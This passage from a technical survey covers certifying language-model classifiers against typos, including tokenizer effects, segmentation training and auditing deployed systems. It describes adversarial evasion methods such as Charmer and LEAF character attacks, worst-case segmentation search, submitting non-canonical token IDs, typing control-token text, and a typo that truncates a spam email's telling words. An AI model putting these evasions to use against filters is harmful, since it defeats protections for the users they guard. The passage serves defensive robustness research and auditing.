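RoBERTa, a subword model, was more accurate than PIXEL on both tasks even at the highest typo rate. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokenizer, but it is still relevant to choosing a model. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and PIXEL's clean accuracy on MNLI is 21 points lower than RoBERTa's.

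PIXEL was also hard to fine-tune. Tang and colleagues trained each model on MNLI at six learning rates with ten random starts per rate. All 60 BERT runs learned the task within ten epochs (passes through the training data), but only 33 of the 60 PIXEL runs did. In longer runs, the PIXEL models that succeeded reached their best score after a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT.

Drawing the text as an image makes swaps between identical-looking characters easy to certify. If the font draws the Latin a and the Cyrillic а identically, swapping them leaves the image unchanged, so the answer cannot change. Insertions are harder to certify because an extra letter pushes the rest of the line to the right, which can change the pixels in every later patch, even though the number of patches stays nearly the same. The number of changed patches then grows with the length of the text, as it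 does with fixed blocks of characters. PIXEL's good results under typos therefore come from what the network learned, and a proof would still have to account for all the shifted patches.

### Training on different segmentations of the same text

A developer who keeps the subword tokenizer can vary the segmentation during training. Kudo did this for Unigram tokenizers in 2018. BPE-dropout, introduced in 2020 by Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, does the same for BPE by skipping merges at random. In the toy tokenizer, skipping the last merge splits "lower" into low|er, and skipping (e, r) gives low|e|r.

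This training leaves the text unchanged and uses mostly non-canonical token sequences for it. It never includes typos, which produce the canonical tokens of a different text.

The training may still help indirectly. The misspelling "lowar" becomes low|a|r, which is three token edits from the single token "lower" but only one from low|e|r. The misspelling "lxower" becomes l|x|o|w|er, which is five edits from "lower" but only one from l|o|w|er. If the model has learned to treat all segmentations of "lower" alike, it has less to learn about the misspellings. A certificate could use this only with a proof that the model treats them alike.

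BPE-dropout is hard to control. Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to one sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer. Skipping 10% of merges added an average of 0.75 splits, while skipping 50% added an average of 22, ranging from 6 to 44. The method also produces some segmentations much more often than others.

A newer method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a random token and splits it into two smaller tokens. It cannot reach every segmentation. If neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, for example, it cannot turn "revolution" into re|vol|ution, because the first split would have to produce one of them. Steger and colleagues therefore developed alternatives that sample more evenly. One of them, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of the input that are k token edits from the canonical one.

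In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% correctly, but accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the test questions were split into tokens at random. Adding extra splits to the training data, equal to 10% of the token count, reduced the drop to 11.7 points with StochasTok and 4.8 with Uniform-K. With 50% extra splits, Uniform-K reduced the drop to 0.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary segmentations was 96.2%.

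Searching for the worst segmentation reduced accuracy much more than random splitting did. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for the ordinarily trained model and to 69.6% for a model trained with Uniform-K. The search is greedy and may miss the worst segmentation, so 69.6% is an upper bound on the Uniform-K model's worst-case accuracy.

Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to segmentation. On other tasks, *Broken Tokens?* by Zheng and colleagues found that models often cope with segmentations they have not seen in training, especially if they have been trained to follow instructions. Steger and colleagues found similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With ten solved examples in the prompt, randomly re-segmenting the question lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 79.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science questions. All these tests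 left the text unchanged, so they show that the models could recover words from unfamiliar tokens, but they did not test whether the models could recognize words with wrong letters.

### Tests and training with changed text

In one experiment, Steger and colleagues did change the text. They trained a small model with 50 million parameters from scratch, once with ordinary segmentation and once with StochasTok, and tested both on the questions that Altıntaş and colleagues had assembled. With ordinary tokenization at test time, which is what a typo produces, the results were mixed:

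| Accuracy | Ordinary training | StochasTok training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from hitting a neighbouring key | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Historical spellings | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Contractions | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| Abbreviations | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| All questions | 37.5% | 36.2% |

The gain on neighbouring keys is encouraging, but it could amount to five more correct answers out of 41, and the model was weak to begin with. When the researchers also added random splits to the altered questions, StochasTok training raised overall accuracy from 29.7% to 35.4%. However, an attacker who can only type cannot produce the non-canonical segmentation that this test combines with changed text.

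Using random segmentation from the start of training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because it also learns to predict non-canonical sequences. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on ordinary text. Fine-tuning can avoid this by splitting the input at random while keeping the target answers canonical.

*LiteToken* changes the tokenizer but not how the model is trained. BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones, and some of the shorter ones rarely appear in the final tokenization. For example, Qwen's vocabulary includes "includ", which later merges nearly always extend to "include" or "including". Misspellings are one of the few things that produce these leftover tokens, so a typo can give the network a token it has had little training on.

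The method finds leftovers by comparing how often a token appears in the final output with how often it appears as part of larger tokens. It keeps tokens with varied neighbours, such as "re", because these are often meaningful word parts. On English web text, it identified 5% of Qwen's Latin-alphabet tokens as leftovers, 8% of Llama 3's and 10% of Gemma 3's. The method then splits any leftover in a tokenized text and tries to merge the parts again without it. For example, "cor" and "ruptions" become "corruption" and "s". The paper reports better robustness to misspelled input without retraining the model.

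A tokenizer with better-trained tokens does not necessarily have a smaller constant. If "lo" counts as a leftover in the toy tokenizer, removing it turns lo|er into l|o|er. Across the 281 single edits to "lower", the largest token distance stays at 5 and the average rises from 3.1 to 3.3. The theorems about merges no longer apply directly, because the new output doesn't follow the merge table. The piece-length bound still holds as long as the program never merges tokens across pieces.

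Training on misspelled text exposes the model to the kind of input a typo certificate covers. Bao and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the subword Llama model's robustness score from 59.7 to 68.7 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points. In the Charmer experiments, training against one-character attacks also made BERT harder to attack. For typo certificates, the evidence for this kind of training is stronger than for random segmentation.

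### How a more tolerant model affects the proof

Typo tolerance helps a certificate most when the proof method is exhaustive checking, because a text becomes certifiable once training leaves it with no harmful typos. Switching to a byte model makes each run slower. At Edman and Fraser's ratio, checking a 100-character sentence would take about 43 seconds instead of 12.

With random word deletion, the certified radius depends on the model's accuracy on texts with missing words, and typo tolerance has no direct effect on it. At a deletion rate of 90%, an edited word is missing from 90% of the copies, and the proof assumes the worst case for the other 10%, however well the model handles typos. If training on texts with missing words moves the vote from 80–20 to 98–2, the radius grows from 3 words to 6.

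The choice of model matters more with random character deletion, because a subword tokenizer recombines the surviving letters into unfamiliar tokens, while a byte model receives them unchanged. The malware classifier tolerated heavy byte deletion on long files, but it is still unknown whether a byte model could classify ordinary sentences from scattered letters.

Random segmentation can't replace deletion as the noise. Splitting a text at random doesn't change its spelling, so no split of "lower" matches any split of "lowar". Without overlap, even a unanimous vote over many splits gives a radius of 0.

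Training helps a Lipschitz certificate if it increases the margin relative to L. Steger and colleagues found that after training with random segmentation, the model's internal vectors for different segmentations of the same word were closer together, especially in later layers. They interpret this as a sign of smaller local Lipschitz constants. But they averaged over 50 random segmentations of each of the 1,000 most common English words, and L has to cover the worst case.

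## Testing whether a certificate covers the deployed system

A certificate applies to f(x) = g(T(x)), with the tokenizer T and model g as defined in the proof. The deployed system may truncate text at a different length, use another version of the tokenizer or accept inputs that the proof excluded. Seven checks find most such differences: unit, normalization, truncation, position, unknown tokens, implementation and entry point. An auditor can then attack the deployed system to see whether any certified answer changes.

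### Units and normalization

A radius of 6 may count characters, bytes, words or tokens, so it can cover anything from six typos to none. Even "character" is ambiguous. Software usually counts Unicode code points, so inserting a thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone, which a user types with one tap, counts as two edits, or as eight if the radius is in bytes. If the prover converted the radius wrongly, an auditor who counts edits independently may find a text within the stated radius that gets a different answer.

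A normalizer affects which edits change the network's input. In their work on Levenshtein certificates, Abad Rocamora and colleagues convert capitals to lower case, so typing "Lower" for "lower" has no effect. If the deployed system keeps capitals, the same edit reaches the network and the proof does not cover it.

Normalizers can also enlarge an edit. Hugging Face lists an option for BERT's normalizer that puts spaces around Chinese characters. With this option on, typing 中 inside "lower" produces "lo 中 wer", which is one insertion in the raw text but three after normalization. A radius of 2 measured on normalized text does not cover this edit. The rule that one character edit causes at most two word edits also fails if the program splits the text into words after normalizing it, because one word has become three. Counting edits on the raw text and treating the normalizer as part of the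 system avoids both problems.

The auditor also needs to check how the system handles invisible characters. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space, which readers can't see, was added after every character. That many edits would exceed any radius discussed here, but adding a single zero-width space is an ordinary one-character edit. BERT's text cleaning deletes it, while GPT-2's tokenizer has no normalizer, so it receives three extra bytes. A certificate whose alphabet leaves out such characters is valid only if the system removes or rejects them. To check, the auditor can tokenize pairs of texts that differ only in capitals, accents or invisible characters, and compare the results with what the proof assumes.

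### Truncation

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including a start marker and an end marker, which leaves 510 for the text. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, the library truncates the text before adding the markers and any padding. By default, it cuts from the right.

Suppose an email has exactly 510 tokens, starts with "lower" and ends with "send your bank password", with one token for each of these words. An attacker types an x after the l. If the tokenizer splits "lxower" into five tokens, as the toy tokenizer does, the email now has 514 tokens and the library drops the last four, "send your bank password", which are probably the most useful words for a spam filter.

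The token distance between the two inputs is now 9 instead of 5, because four tokens have also disappeared from the end. In general, truncation can at most double the token distance. If D edits turn one sequence into the other, the sequences get at most D places out of step, so fixing the ends takes at most D more edits. A Lipschitz certificate for a text near the limit therefore needs

2 × L × D(k) < m,

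where D(k) is again the largest token distance that k character edits can cause. The factor of 2 is unnecessary if the original token count plus D(k) is at most 510. At 10 tokens per edit and k = 3, this is true of texts with up to 480 tokens.

For random word deletion, the certificate's coverage depends on when the program truncates the text. If the program deletes words from the full text and then truncates each copy, the proof covers the truncation as part of the black box. If it truncates first, the typo changes one word and removes four others. That makes five word edits, so a radius of 6 words covers only one such typo.

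In tasks with two texts, the library shortens the longer text first by default, so a typo in a short question can cause words to be cut from a long passage. A related problem occurs in systems that split long documents into windows, where extra tokens shift the contents of every later window.

An auditor can detect truncation by converting the model's actual input back into text and checking that the last words are there. Truncation may also explain a result in *Antares-Smaug*, where adding 300 words that promoted a wrong answer succeeded on 50% of items when the words came before the text, but on 14% when they came after it. The words placed before the text may have pushed part of it out of the window, though the paper did not test this explanation.

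### Position

Extra tokens also matter when the whole text fits within the model's input limit. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. When "lower" at the start of a 100-token text becomes five tokens, the other 99 tokens move four places and receive different position vectors. A proof that counts five token edits and bounds only the change in the token embeddings doesn't account for the changed position vectors of those 99 tokens.

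Llama models encode the distance between tokens instead, so the encoding doesn't change for two tokens on the same side of the edit. But with 50 tokens on each side, 2,500 pairs span the edit, and the distance changes for all of them.

The auditor can test a claimed Lipschitz constant L by inserting a token near the start of a text and measuring the model's lead before and after. If the lead shrinks by more than L, the constant is wrong. The small network that disproved the LipsLev theorem fails a test of this kind. Passing the test does not prove the constant correct, because the auditor may not have tried the worst edit.

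Exhaustive checking and smoothing on raw text are not vulnerable to this mistake, because they run the real network with its real positions.

### Unknown tokens and byte fallback

Inserting or substituting a letter missing from BERT's vocabulary anywhere in "lower" turns the whole word into the unknown token. The six possible insertions and five possible substitutions of that letter therefore give the network the same input. With 1,000 such letters, one model run checks 11,000 edits.

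An attacker can erase any word, including the "not" in a film review, with one edit that turns it into an unknown token. A prover who takes the alphabet from the characters in a dataset may never test these edits, even though the deployed system accepts them. An auditor can check for this by inserting characters from other scripts into certified texts and counting the unknown tokens.

Other tokenizers fall back to bytes for symbols outside their vocabulary, as Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) describe for Google's Gemma 3 in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving*. One rare symbol can then produce four tokens, so the piece-length bound has to count bytes. Inserting such a symbol into "lower" gives a safe limit of 9 tokens, while counting characters would give 6.

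### Whether the two tokenizers agree

A vocabulary alone does not determine how a tokenizer splits text. In an example from *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025), "quantize" becomes qu|an|tize under the standard BPE merges, quanti|z|e when the tokenizer takes the longest match from the left, and quant|ize when it uses the fewest tokens.

They then changed the encoding method for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model without retraining it. The table shows the average token distance from the standard encoding on 5,899 writing prompts, accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and ARC), and a score for how closely the model's open-ended writing resembles human text.

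| Encoding | Token distance | MMLU | ARC | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merges | 0 | 65.6% | 86.9% | 0.904 |
| Fewest tokens | 24.7 | 67.8% | 86.3% | 0.927 |
| Longest match from the left | 29.6 | 70.5% | 90.3% | 0.985 |
| Merges in random order | 692.0 | 61.7% | 85.3% | 0.245 |
| Single characters | 797.0 | 62.4% | 86.0% | 0.399 |

The fewest-tokens and longest-match methods encoded every writing prompt differently from the standard method, yet accuracy on the questions stayed about the same or rose. Applying the merges in random order lowered the MMLU score by only about 4 points. A benchmark score can therefore look normal when the wrong tokenizer is deployed. The certificate would still be void, because the prover computed the model's lead from different tokens.

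Software can also pass its own tests without matching the reference. Siavashi and colleagues examined GPUTOK, a tokenizer that runs on graphics processors. GPUTOK leaves out the pre-tokenizer, so it produced 989,225 tokens from a text that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into 1,000,000. Its built-in test did not detect the error because the test compared GPUTOK's output with that of another program that follows the same incomplete rules.

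*Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) reports that fastokens, an optional tokenizer in a common model server, returned wrong tokens for 78 of 279 requests. Fastokens reuses earlier tokens without checking the place where old and new text meet.

Comparisons need difficult texts as well as ordinary ones. The Unicode mismatch in Gigatoken rarely appeared on ordinary web documents. When Zhang and Cao deliberately removed a normalization check from their own system, a set of difficult strings exposed the error in 2,115 of 100,000 cases.

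The comparison should cover the complete ordered sequence of token numbers. Siavashi and colleagues point out that matching token counts or decoded text is not enough. Their comparison leaves out truncation, padding and chat templates (the fixed text a chat system puts around a user's message), so the auditor has to compare those separately.

For a given certificate, the tokenizers only need to agree on the texts in its perturbation set. For a 100-character sentence and one edit, the set contains about 12,000 texts, or 1.2 million characters. Zhang and Cao give a speed of 3 to 4 megabytes a second for the Hugging Face tokenizer, so encoding them all takes less than a second. For more edits, Nidhögg's method can determine whether the tokenizers agree on all texts, if it supports both tokenizers.

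### Where text enters the system

A character certificate assumes that the attacker can only submit text. But Hugging Face's encoding function also accepts a list of pre-split words, and some model servers accept token IDs directly. Through either, an attacker could submit the two tokens low|er instead of the canonical single token "lower". The certificate does not cover that sequence, and Steger and colleagues' search for harmful segmentations shows how much damage such sequences can do.

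Non-canonical tokens can also appear without an attacker. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports that language models sometimes reproduce a word with different tokens from those in the prompt, although both sequences decode to the same text. A safety classifier that receives another model's output as tokens may therefore get a sequence the certificate doesn't cover. Decoding the tokens and retokenizing the text removes the problem.

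Some systems recognize control tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text, even in text that a user typed. The library never splits these tokens, so one edit that completes a control token's text may turn several ordinary tokens into that control token. The auditor can test for this by typing a control token's text into the user's field and checking whether the tokenizer returns ordinary tokens or the control token.

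In a chat system, the auditor should also edit the first and last characters of the message, because they may merge with the surrounding template.

### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

A system's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed edit. It lies between the system's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack only if both are computed for the same system, test inputs, alphabet and allowed operations.

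Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, is a suitable source for the upper bound because it uses all three character operations. It tries a space at every position in the text and keeps the 20 positions where this hurts the correct class most. It then tries every character at those positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats until the model's answer changes or it has used all k edits.

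For a 100-character text and a 60-symbol alphabet, Charmer takes about 1,400 model runs per edit. Two edits take about 2,800 runs, compared with 70 million for exhaustive checking. Charmer needs fewer runs because it chooses one edit before looking for the next, so it can miss two edits that do harm only in combination.

When one edit is allowed, Charmer misses very few vulnerable inputs, at least on small networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran both Charmer and exhaustive checking on character-level networks in 12 settings (four datasets and three norms), and the accuracies never differed by more than 0.17 percentage points. On AG-News, accuracy under Charmer was 62.20%, just above the exact figure, so nearly all of the gap between accuracy under Charmer and LipsLev's certified accuracy came from the looseness of the certificate.

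At two edits, the bracket ran from 13.93% to 46.47%. There was no exact figure to narrow it, and the lower end depends on the theorem with the gap. These brackets also apply only to the 1,000 texts tested. On another random sample of 1,000 texts, an accuracy near 62% could easily differ by 3 points.

The same group later developed a faster attack, LEAF, presented in *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). LEAF tests up to 50 random positions by placing a space at each, picks the most damaging position and tries up to 50 random characters there. It attacked 128 sentences in 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer.

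They designed LEAF for training, and it works nearly as well as Charmer for that purpose. After one round of training, a text encoder reached 59.8% accuracy under attack with LEAF and 60.2% with Charmer. But the researchers still used Charmer with 20 positions to measure those results. LEAF searches fewer edits, so as a test it would usually give a looser upper bound. It has replaced Charmer as a training tool but not as the test. (LEAF's training can also exclude edits that create new English words, such as "lover" for "lower". A certificate with that exclusion would cover fewer typos.)

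Attacking certified inputs through the deployed system's normal interface also tests the certificates. If a deterministic certificate has a radius of 2 and the attack changes the answer with two allowed edits, the proof is wrong or the deployed system differs from the one in the proof. With randomized smoothing, a few such failures are possible at 95% confidence, but many would indicate an error. The auditor should confirm each failure with fresh random copies, because a close vote can change by chance.

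Attacking a smoothed system requires a lot of computation. Testing 1,400 candidate texts takes 1.4 million model runs if every vote uses 1,000 copies. An auditor can reduce this by searching with fewer copies and using the full vote only for the most promising texts.

### What a published certificate should state

- The allowed operations, the alphabet, the number of edits, and the rules for spaces, invisible characters and edits that form real words. If the attacker cannot both insert and delete, it should also give the direction in which it measures distance.
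- The unit of the original proof, the definition of a character, and the calculation that converts one to the other.
- The exact tokenizer, including its normalizer, Unicode version, pre-tokenizer, vocabulary, merge table, encoding method, and treatment of unknown characters and control tokens.
- The maximum input length, which end the program cuts, and whether it cuts before or after adding noise.
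- How the proof accounts for changes in token positions.
- The entry points it covers and any fixed text around the user's input.
- The model's weights and numerical precision and, for a smoothed model, the noise, the number of copies and the voting rule.
- Whether the certificate is deterministic or probabilistic. If probabilistic, whether the stated confidence applies to each input or to the whole test set.
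- Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under a named attack at each k, with the attack's settings, the number of test inputs and the method of choosing them. Inputs on which the verifier ran out of time should count as uncertified.
- The results of comparing the deployed tokenizer with the one in the proof, including the texts used.
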